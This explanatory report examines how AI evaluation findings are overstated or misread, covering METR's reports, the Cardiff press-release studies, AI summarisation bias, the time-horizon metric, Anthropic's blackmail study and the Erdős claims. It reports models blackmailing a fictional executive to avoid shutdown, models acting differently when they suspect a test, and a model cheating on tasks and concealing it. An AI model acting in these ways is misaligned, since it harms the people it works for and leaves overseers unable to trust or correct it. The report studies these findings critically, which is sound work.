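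### Evaluators and the companies they test

Outside evaluators can be the best check on a developer's safety claims, but they often need the developer's permission to publish what they learn. In November 2025 METR opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a note that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR had put a similar note on its GPT-5 report that August. Both times, METR said the review was required because OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement.

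METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI, which would check for confidential material but would not judge the conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

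Such an agreement can keep evidence out of a published report. In the report, METR assumed that OpenAI's models would stay below a certain level of ability for the next six months, based partly on information it could not print. Readers learn only that "OpenAI shared confidential information related to our assumptions." METR found the information persuasive, which is some evidence for the assumption, but readers cannot check it.

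METR's own writers can also lack information. Under the confidentiality policy described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Someone hired to explain the findings may have little time to study them before publication.

The arrangement changed in 2026, though not for every report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models but had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. The companies could still remove private information about themselves. Any of them could also have left the project before approving such information, and METR would not have told the public.

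METR said that its wish to keep good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. One reader commented that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

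That is probably right about access, but METR has protected itself from some other pressures. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, though it discloses on its website that it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. It also tests some models after release without involving their developers, which avoids the approval problem but gives it less to examine.

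In June 2026, a month after the industry report appeared, OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve a METR text, this time on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) still reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI allowed these findings to be published, but that does not show what a developer would do with more damaging ones.

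Suppose METR had run the 200 biological weapons tests under the June agreement. If METR could repeat the test on a public version of the model, it could publish the four failures even if OpenAI objected. If the failures appeared only in private records that OpenAI had shared, OpenAI could legally stop METR from mentioning them. METR could then refuse to endorse the sentence "Our new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", but it might not be able to explain why.

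OpenAI announced new agreements on November 16 with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The evaluators will work inside the company under published protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and when they may publish, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

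## Studies of press releases and summaries: where overstatement enters

Most overstatements about AI break no law, so no court or regulator counts them. In health research, a group at Cardiff University spent years comparing scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them to find out at which step claims get stronger. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for AI developers, so the health studies are the closest evidence available.

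### British universities in 2011

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. It looked for advice that went further than the paper's, causal claims based only on a correlation, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals or cells.

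The researchers rated claims about cause on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks low, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" highest. They counted a release as overstating the finding if its headline or first two sentences made a stronger claim than the paper's abstract or discussion.

Of the press releases that could have made each kind of overstatement, 40% overstated the advice, 33% overstated cause and 36% overstated the relevance to people. Sumner and colleagues did not check whether the papers themselves were right. They suspect that many papers already claim too much, which would make the true rates higher. But a fair press release can also look overstated if the paper is too cautious.

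News stories mostly followed the releases. When a release overstated cause, 81% of the stories about it did so too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. The researchers express this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of overstatement are the number of stories that overstate divided by the number that do not:

| Per 100 news stories | Overstate cause | Do not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
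| Release overstated cause | 81 | 19 | 81 ÷ 19 = 4.3 |
| Release did not | 18 | 82 | 18 ÷ 82 = 0.22 |

Dividing 4.3 by 0.22 gives an odds ratio of about 20. Overstatement was four and a half times as common after an overstated release (81% versus 18%), but the odds ratio is easy to misreport as "20 times as common". The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about people.

These findings do not prove that the releases caused the overstated news. A press officer and a reporter might independently make the same mistake about a paper on wine and cancer. That is probably not the usual explanation, because other research shows that reporters rely heavily on press releases, but a study that only observes releases and stories cannot rule it out.

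Sumner and colleagues hold scientists, rather than press officers, mainly responsible for overstatement in university press releases, because scientists help to draft most releases and approve them before they go out. A researcher's approval is evidently a weak safeguard when the researcher also benefits from the attention.

The overstated releases did not get significantly more coverage. Of those that overstated cause, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The margin of error on that difference runs from 9 percentage points lower to 22 points higher, so a fairly useful advantage could have gone undetected.

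### Replications

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered the same questions for press releases from scientific and medical journals, with broadly similar results. The group then repeated the university study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, this time with two people coding every document independently. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reported that two of the three main results held up.

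| Kind of overstatement | Releases that overstated, 2011 | Releases that overstated, 2014–15 | Overstated news after overstated / other releases, 2011 | Overstated news after overstated / other releases, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

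The result for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because of how they defined overstatement. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer might sensibly warn readers not to eat too much. The coders had to count that warning as overstatement because it was not in the paper.

Overstatement of animal research probably fell because most of the universities signed an agreement in 2014 to be open about such research, including in press releases. Press officers and researchers had told the group that they sometimes avoided mentioning animals so as not to identify the laboratories that kept them. It is much harder to write as if a study was about people once the release mentions mice.

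According to Bratton and colleagues, a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues examined 129 university press releases from 2015 and found that the overstated ones were 1.5 times as likely as the others to get news coverage. The lower end of the margin of error was 1.02, so the advantage may have been tiny. Still, the claim that overstatement brings no extra coverage rests mainly on British data from one research group.

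The Cardiff group later reported a fall in overstated causal claims in press releases (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 2020). The group's earlier study of health news may have embarrassed press offices into taking more care, but their practices could have been changing anyway.

### A trial with real press releases

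The Cardiff group tested whether a release's wording changes the news by altering some releases and leaving others alone. Nine British press offices at journals, universities and research funders agreed to send in their health releases just before publication. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 312 of these releases to four groups.

In one group, the researchers suggested rewording the headline and main claims to fit the evidence, for example by changing "increases" to "may increase" for a correlation. In a second group, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions. In the control group, the researchers only suggested replacing an unimportant word, such as "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Two researchers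 who did not know which group a release belonged to then coded the resulting 2,257 news stories.

Many of the drafts in the trial were already careful when they arrived, including those in the control group. Over 30% of them had an explicit caveat about cause, compared with fewer than 10% of the same offices' earlier releases on correlational studies. The press offices also turned down many of the researchers' suggestions, accepting 41% of the changes to headlines, 60% of those to main claims and 59% of the added statements. In the end, 76% of the headlines on correlational studies were suitably cautious where the researchers had suggested rewording, compared with 70% where they had not. Such a small difference between the releases was unlikely to have much effect on the news.

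| News stories | Researchers suggested the change / did not | Final release had the careful wording / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

Only the middle column uses the random assignment, and its only statistically significant difference is in headlines. That difference came from the group that got both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that got only the rewording suggestion. The differences in the last column are larger, but they come from comparing releases as the press offices issued them. They have the same weakness as the 2014 study, because a careful press office may differ from others in many ways.

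The trial is therefore weak evidence that careful wording causes careful news, but better evidence that it does little harm to coverage. In the randomized comparison, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested rewording. For the added statements, the figures were 53% with a suggestion and 56% without. Releases that actually contained such a statement got coverage more often than those that did not (66% against 52%), though press officers may have taken more care with stories they expected to be popular.

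Four out of five stories left out the caveat even when the release had one. Stories kept careful wording in the main claim much more often, which suggests that the most important limitation belongs in the claim itself. METR independently reached the same conclusion when it put the programmers' experience and the size of their projects in the title and subtitle of its graph.

### How readers respond to caveats

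Adams and colleagues report that Bott and colleagues, also at Cardiff, found that caveats in science news made readers rate the researchers as less confident but did not lower readers' interest. In another of Bott's experiments, trainee journalists chose newsworthy stories from press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices. The trainees said they chose mostly for the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

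These experiments do not settle how admitting doubt affects readers' trust, as distinct from their interest. Readers who find a researcher less confident might think better of them for admitting doubt, or might conclude that the work is poor. Trust matters a good deal to a safety institute or a nonprofit, which needs people to believe its findings more than it needs to entertain them.

Too many caveats make a text harder to read. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four doctoral students paragraphs from computer science papers that an AI model had rewritten, either to polish them or to satisfy a critical reviewer. The students rated the polished versions 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading. They rated the versions meant for a reviewer, which were heavily qualified, 5.05 and thought their authors much less certain. They answered every comprehension question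 correctly for both versions. Four specialists are too few to show much about readers in general, and the two versions differed in more than their caveats.

Leaving out a qualification can also mislead readers, even when no word is obviously too strong. "AI tools slow programmers down" omits how many programmers, and which ones. Linguists call this kind of statement a generic. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that scientists and the public interpret generics differently, so a researcher may approve a sentence without realizing how broadly others will read it. This is a good reason to show a draft to someone outside the field as well as to the researchers.

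### Summaries written by AI

Many companies now use AI to write at least part of their press releases. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that a detection method flagged 2% to 3% of the text in corporate releases before ChatGPT existed, all of it wrongly. The flagged share rose sharply from early 2023.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. It counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, used the present tense for a past result, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one paper reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young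 people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Peters and Chin-Yee asked language models to summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion. Given a simple request for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 included a broad conclusion in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. The difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts was not statistically significant. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the count. It rose to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for DeepSeek, but fell to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

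Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict test. They counted changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" as overgeneralization, though many editors would make that change without hesitation. They also did not judge whether the broader conclusion was justified.

They compared some of the models with experts who summarize medical papers for doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. Their abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, this odds ratio would mean that 76% of the AI summaries did, less than twice as many. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) repeats the phrase. Press officers at a medical school might also have drawn broad conclusions more often than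 these experts, who write for other specialists and have little reason to promote the research.

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are well out of date. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven newer systems on a harder task, searching for sources and writing a report that cites them. An AI judge compared each main conclusion with the cited documents and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

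Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more. The figures were 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had done best in the 2025 study, so a good result on one kind of summary is weak evidence of a good result on another. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

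Much of the overstatement arose because the models cited documents they hadn't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which rarely include a paper's caveats. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither step worked nearly as well alone. A communicator who gives a model the whole paper should get a better draft, but would still have to check it.

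Newer models can also understate claims. Liao and colleagues asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none.

Two doctoral students checked a sample of rewrites meant to address a reviewer's likely concerns against the full papers. Both judged 13 of 18 retractions warranted and only one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful, and both students considered 36 of 60 redundant. None of the models added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph. The same model can thus be too cautious or leave an overstatement in place, depending on the request, and someone who knows the evidence has to check for both.

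### Overstatement in the papers themselves

The Cardiff studies judged everything that followed a paper against the paper itself, which would be risky in AI research. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counted words that exaggerate novelty, importance and similar qualities in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The frequency of these words rose by about half, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. Abstracts in other fields changed more slowly.

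Cautious words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" have also become rarer in machine-learning abstracts. *SciZoom* (2026) found that they fell by 22.8% after the arrival of AI writing tools, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while confident words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed about as common. AI tools may have caused the drop, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Word counts are a crude measure of overstatement, because an important result deserves to be called important and "may" is often just a habit. But a communicator who faithfully reproduces an inflated abstract will publish an inflated explainer, so they have to compare the abstract with the results, which is harder than comparing a draft with the abstract.

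### What AI companies publish

Studies of AI companies' own publications have mostly looked for missing information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the chemical and biological weapons sections of the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared these sections with a reporting standard that all three companies had helped to write, and invited the companies to dispute their judgments.

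At least one company fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. No company printed a sample question from its tests or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. The system cards were among the most detailed of their time, so the average card was probably worse.

Two of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. The test's makers later used a harder version, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and the makers had not yet published their recommended one, so this was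 not deception. But readers could still have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

In both cases the missing information made a model look less capable than it was. Health researchers usually look for the opposite problem, findings that sound more impressive than they should. An AI developer has reasons to both overstate and understate its model's abilities, since it wants customers to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. Anyone checking AI companies for overstatement therefore also has to check whether they understate dangerous abilities.

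*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and that the published results were often too vague to guide policy. A test without safeguards shows what someone could do if the safeguards failed, while a test with them shows how well they work. A company that publishes only one of these results can mislead readers even if its numbers are accurate.

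Stein-Perlman (2025) argues more broadly, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published strong results on dangerous abilities and concluded that their models were safe, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. This is a critic's argument rather than a measured rate, but readers can check whether the companies' reports include the explanation. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) likewise warns policymakers that AI companies often test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims.

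*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR, an outside evaluator, is therefore more candid than usual in noting that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text.

*Silent Updates* (2026), an audit of nine AI providers, found that seven published numerical safety results and six compared successive versions of their models. xAI publicly corrected an earlier mistake. But the providers had no public way to match a set of results to the exact model in use. If a company changes a model but keeps its name, a previously accurate explainer can become wrong.

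Some evidence also favours the companies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine tests whose scores leading developers publish with ten whose scores they do not. Models should look better on the published tests if developers trained for them or reported only flattering scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 tests, the analysis could have missed a modest bias, and it did not examine how the companies described their scores.

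Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied OpenAI's vocabulary. Of the 424 articles they collected from its website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, only 16 used "ethics" or a related word. The 2024 articles used "safe" and "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. Ethics came up more often in OpenAI's research publications, in 31 of 180.

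Wilfley and colleagues connect this pattern with the criticism that companies use ethical language to protect their reputations. The counts show which subjects OpenAI prefers to talk about, which reveals something about its institutional messaging, but not whether what it wrote about safety was true. The counts also need careful reading. For example, "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, probably because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI was then working on.

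### From universities to AI developers

The connection between press releases and news probably applies to AI as well. AI reporters are also short of time, and a system card of more than 200 pages gives them a strong reason to use the company's summary. But news can be overstated even when the release is accurate, as the Cardiff group found. In 2019, headline writers called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" although OpenAI's post did not.

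The finding that overstatement brings little extra coverage is less useful to AI developers. Universities need reporters to reach the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic can reach customers, investors and regulators the same day through their own websites. An overstatement there could win a customer without producing any extra news coverage. But a famous developer can expect coverage of almost anything important it announces, so it has even less reason than a university to fear that a caveat will put reporters off.

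Overstatement would also be harder to measure at a developer. The Cardiff group could compare a university's press release with a peer-reviewed journal paper. A developer often publishes an announcement and a system card together, without peer review, and its own staff write both. If both make the same inflated claim, comparing them won't reveal it. Researchers would need the underlying data or an outside test of the same model.

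AI developers sell the product they study, which gives them a financial motive for overstatement that most university scientists lack. But universities have motives too, and Sumner and colleagues blamed much of the overstatement in health research on competition and self-promotion among them. Developers are also subject to securities law and, for claims about catastrophic risk, California's SB 53. No study has measured the net effect of these pressures, so the financial motive alone doesn't show that developers overstate more.

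Overstatement also takes different forms in AI and health research. AI researchers can often run experiments, so they have less need to infer cause from a correlation. Writers are more likely to overstate their results by generalizing from a benchmark to a whole job, or from an artificial test to ordinary use, much as health writers generalize from mice to people. British universities seem to have reduced that problem in health research by agreeing to say when a study used animals. AI developers could similarly agree to describe the artificial test in the first sentence of an announcement.

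## Reported episodes: findings overstated or misread

When Anthropic reported in June 2025 that AI models would blackmail an executive, it explained that the test was artificial, but many people still misunderstood the finding. Much the same happened with METR's graph of the tasks AI can complete. In two other cases, the organization's own wording caused the misunderstanding. OpenAI staff wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had discovered an enzyme system.

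The posts, headlines and replies from all four episodes are public, so it is possible to find the step at which a claim changed. But the episodes became known because something went wrong, or because someone thought it had. Reporters have no reason to write about an explainer that readers understood. The episodes therefore cannot show how often AI organizations overstate their findings, or how often people misread them.

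### METR's time horizons

In March 2025 METR published a graph that gives each AI model a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve has this form:

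P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. This means the model would probably complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person that long, if they were like the ones in METR's tests. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for nearly five hours, because the calculation doesn't measure how long the model ran. The model might need only 20 minutes for each task it completes, since models that succeed are usually much faster than people. It will also complete some longer tasks and fail some short ones.

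A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. At 80%, METR's figure for the same model was only 27 minutes.

Other people often omit these distinctions when they describe the graph. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* discusses the results under the heading "Exponential Growth in Agent Autonomy", which is the misreading. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, defines the measure correctly but then tells readers about software work that AI can complete "reliably", although a 50% success rate means failing half the time. Even Epoch AI, which follows these figures closely, introduces them with the phrase "the longest task that the model can complete" before describing the statistics correctly.

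METR has tried to correct the main misunderstanding, that the time horizon is how long an AI agent can act autonomously. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates, includes this in a list of common questions, and the answer begins with "No." METR also warns there that its human times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need, because the people in its tests knew less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job.

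In January 2026, METR (2026) published a longer clarification, which describes the horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR also asked people to take the margins of error seriously. The margin for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained the measure again that month on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). The episode description opens with the question of what a horizon of "4 hours and 50 minutes" means.

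METR (2026) calculated in March that using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. Models that can do most of the tasks in its test set are also hard to measure, because the set had only about 230 tasks and none took a person more than 30 hours.

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. METR (2026) reported that the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. By October, according to Metavert, METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours. It had first reported about 14.5 hours and then corrected a statistical mistake. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen to about 129 days. METR listed some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without a horizon, so these figures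 don't describe the best models of late 2026. They may also overstate the abilities of the models they do cover. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, because the model had not solved the task legitimately.

METR defined its measure correctly from the start, but the short version was misread because a number of hours next to a model's name looks like how long the model works. "Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours" is longer but much harder to misread. A communicator with room for only one number probably shouldn't use this one.

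### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in May 2025, in the system card for its Claude 4 models. Its researchers had given Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced by another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called this one of the system card's most entertaining details and said it had unsurprisingly attracted a lot of media attention.

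A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a fuller study of 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model managed the email of a fictional company and had a goal that the company no longer shared. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often each model threatened him.

| Model | Runs with blackmail | Scenario |
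|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Original |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Original |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Original |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Original |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Original |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Original |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | 1% | Adapted |

The 96% is the share of 100 runs of one story in which Claude Opus 4 sent a threat. It doesn't measure how often Claude threatens the people who use it, and Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests. The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others. Anthropic adapted the scenario for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because they had trouble understanding the original, and for Llama 4 Maverick because it did not blackmail anyone in the original, according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*.

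Anthropic published the main caveats itself. It wrote that it had deliberately left the models with "no other way to achieve their goals", and that they preferred ethical methods when any were available. It acknowledged that real work usually offers more options. The affair and the shutdown also appeared close together in the prompts, which may have suggested blackmail to the models. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic also released its code so that others could repeat the work, which OpenAI had not made possible with GPT-2 in 2019.

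Some reporters included the caveats. Fortune (2025) explained that the scenarios were fictional and that Anthropic had forced the behaviour by limiting the models' choices. The headlines were less careful. VentureBeat's gave a blackmail rate of up to 96% "against executives" without mentioning that the executives were fictional, and its article stated that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions". The headline about "most AI models" stated that they "will resort to blackmail", but the study showed only that they would do so in a situation designed to produce it.

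Anthropic's choice of words contributed to this. "Models consistently chose harm over failure" is a memorable summary but omits that the researchers had removed every other choice. Benjamin Wright, a co-author, told VentureBeat that a misaligned model works against the company using it in order "to preserve itself" or to do what it believes is right. He may have meant this as shorthand, but newspaper readers will think he is describing a motive. The caveats helped people who read the report more than everyone else, who saw only a few words of it.

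Critics accused Anthropic of scaremongering, most prominently David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. He wrote in October 2025 that the company was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it sought rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark rather than to the blackmail study, though the study was one of Anthropic's best-known warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had backed California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main requirements.

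That reply concerned policy. Anthropic defended the experiment itself by saying it had set out to provoke blackmail because similar behaviour could appear in real use if developers did nothing to prevent it. This is a reasonable defence, because a danger can be real even when researchers provoke it on purpose, as engineers do in car crash tests. But crash tests use speeds at which people really drive, while nobody knows how often an AI agent will face a choice like the one in Anthropic's scenario.

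### The critique of scheming research

In July 2025 a group mostly from the UK AI Security Institute published a more scholarly objection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, and compares it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Some researchers took this as a new compound word, but she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace went back through recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's apparent sentences were responses to teachers' prompting.

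Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. Researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often ran no proper control condition, and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also described models in words that assume a mind, such as "pretend" or "want". The group asked for evidence that could persuade a skeptic, but did not argue that scheming was impossible.

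Anthropic's study stands up fairly well to part of this criticism, because it counted outcomes over many runs and varied the conditions rather than relying on an anecdote. It is weaker on language and theory. A model might send the threat to protect itself, or because it was trained on many thrillers and the emails look like the start of one. The 96% rate fits both explanations. The difference would not matter much to the executive, since a threatening email does the same damage either way. It matters to a communicator because self-protection predicts bad behaviour in many other situations, while imitating thrillers predicts it mostly in situations that resemble stories.

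The critique is also useful to editors. "The model tried to save itself" adds a theory to the observation that "the model sent a threatening email in 96 of 100 runs." An editor can allow that theory, but should ask the researchers for the evidence behind it.

Later results have made the subject harder to explain. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that training had reduced covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4% (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The training also made the model more likely to recognize that it was in a test, which may account for part of the improvement. Anthropic found almost no blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, but that model also often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals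 connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

So a headline calling these models cured would have been as wrong as one calling their predecessors blackmailers. Misconduct has also appeared in tests not designed to provoke it. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour during ordinary software tasks. This does not prove that the blackmail scenario was realistic, but it makes it harder to dismiss all reports of model misconduct as products of staged tests.

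### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of 1,103 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, along with the published solutions he knows about, according to Sherwood News. The site lists a problem as open if Bloom knows of no solution, but there may be one in an obscure paper that uses different terminology.

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search for papers on Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew over a few posts. The first post was fairly modest. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems"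 and added that they had all been open for decades.

Sellke's wording was accurate but easy to misunderstand, because "found" can mean either worked out or looked up. Weil's wording was false, because he replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved", which left only the first meaning. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, and many readers concluded that GPT-5 had written ten original proofs.

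Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, but argued that this was still valuable because the mathematical literature is so hard to search.

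Bubeck had a point, because the person who knew the list best had missed these papers, and a tool that can find a forgotten proof saves mathematicians from spending months on a solved problem. OpenAI had a true and interesting result that would have made a good short explainer, with Bloom as the obvious person to quote.

Some of the criticism that followed was also overstated. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had pointed the researchers to other people's papers, and OpenAI's staff, not the model, had described the results as new.

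A simple check would have prevented this error. The claim depended on what "open" meant on one website, and the man who ran the website answered within hours of seeing it. The claim also bypassed the usual route for announcements. An executive with an X account can publish a claim stronger than the researchers' own in a minute, over a weekend, without anyone's sign-off. OpenAI's communications staff may not have seen the post before it appeared.

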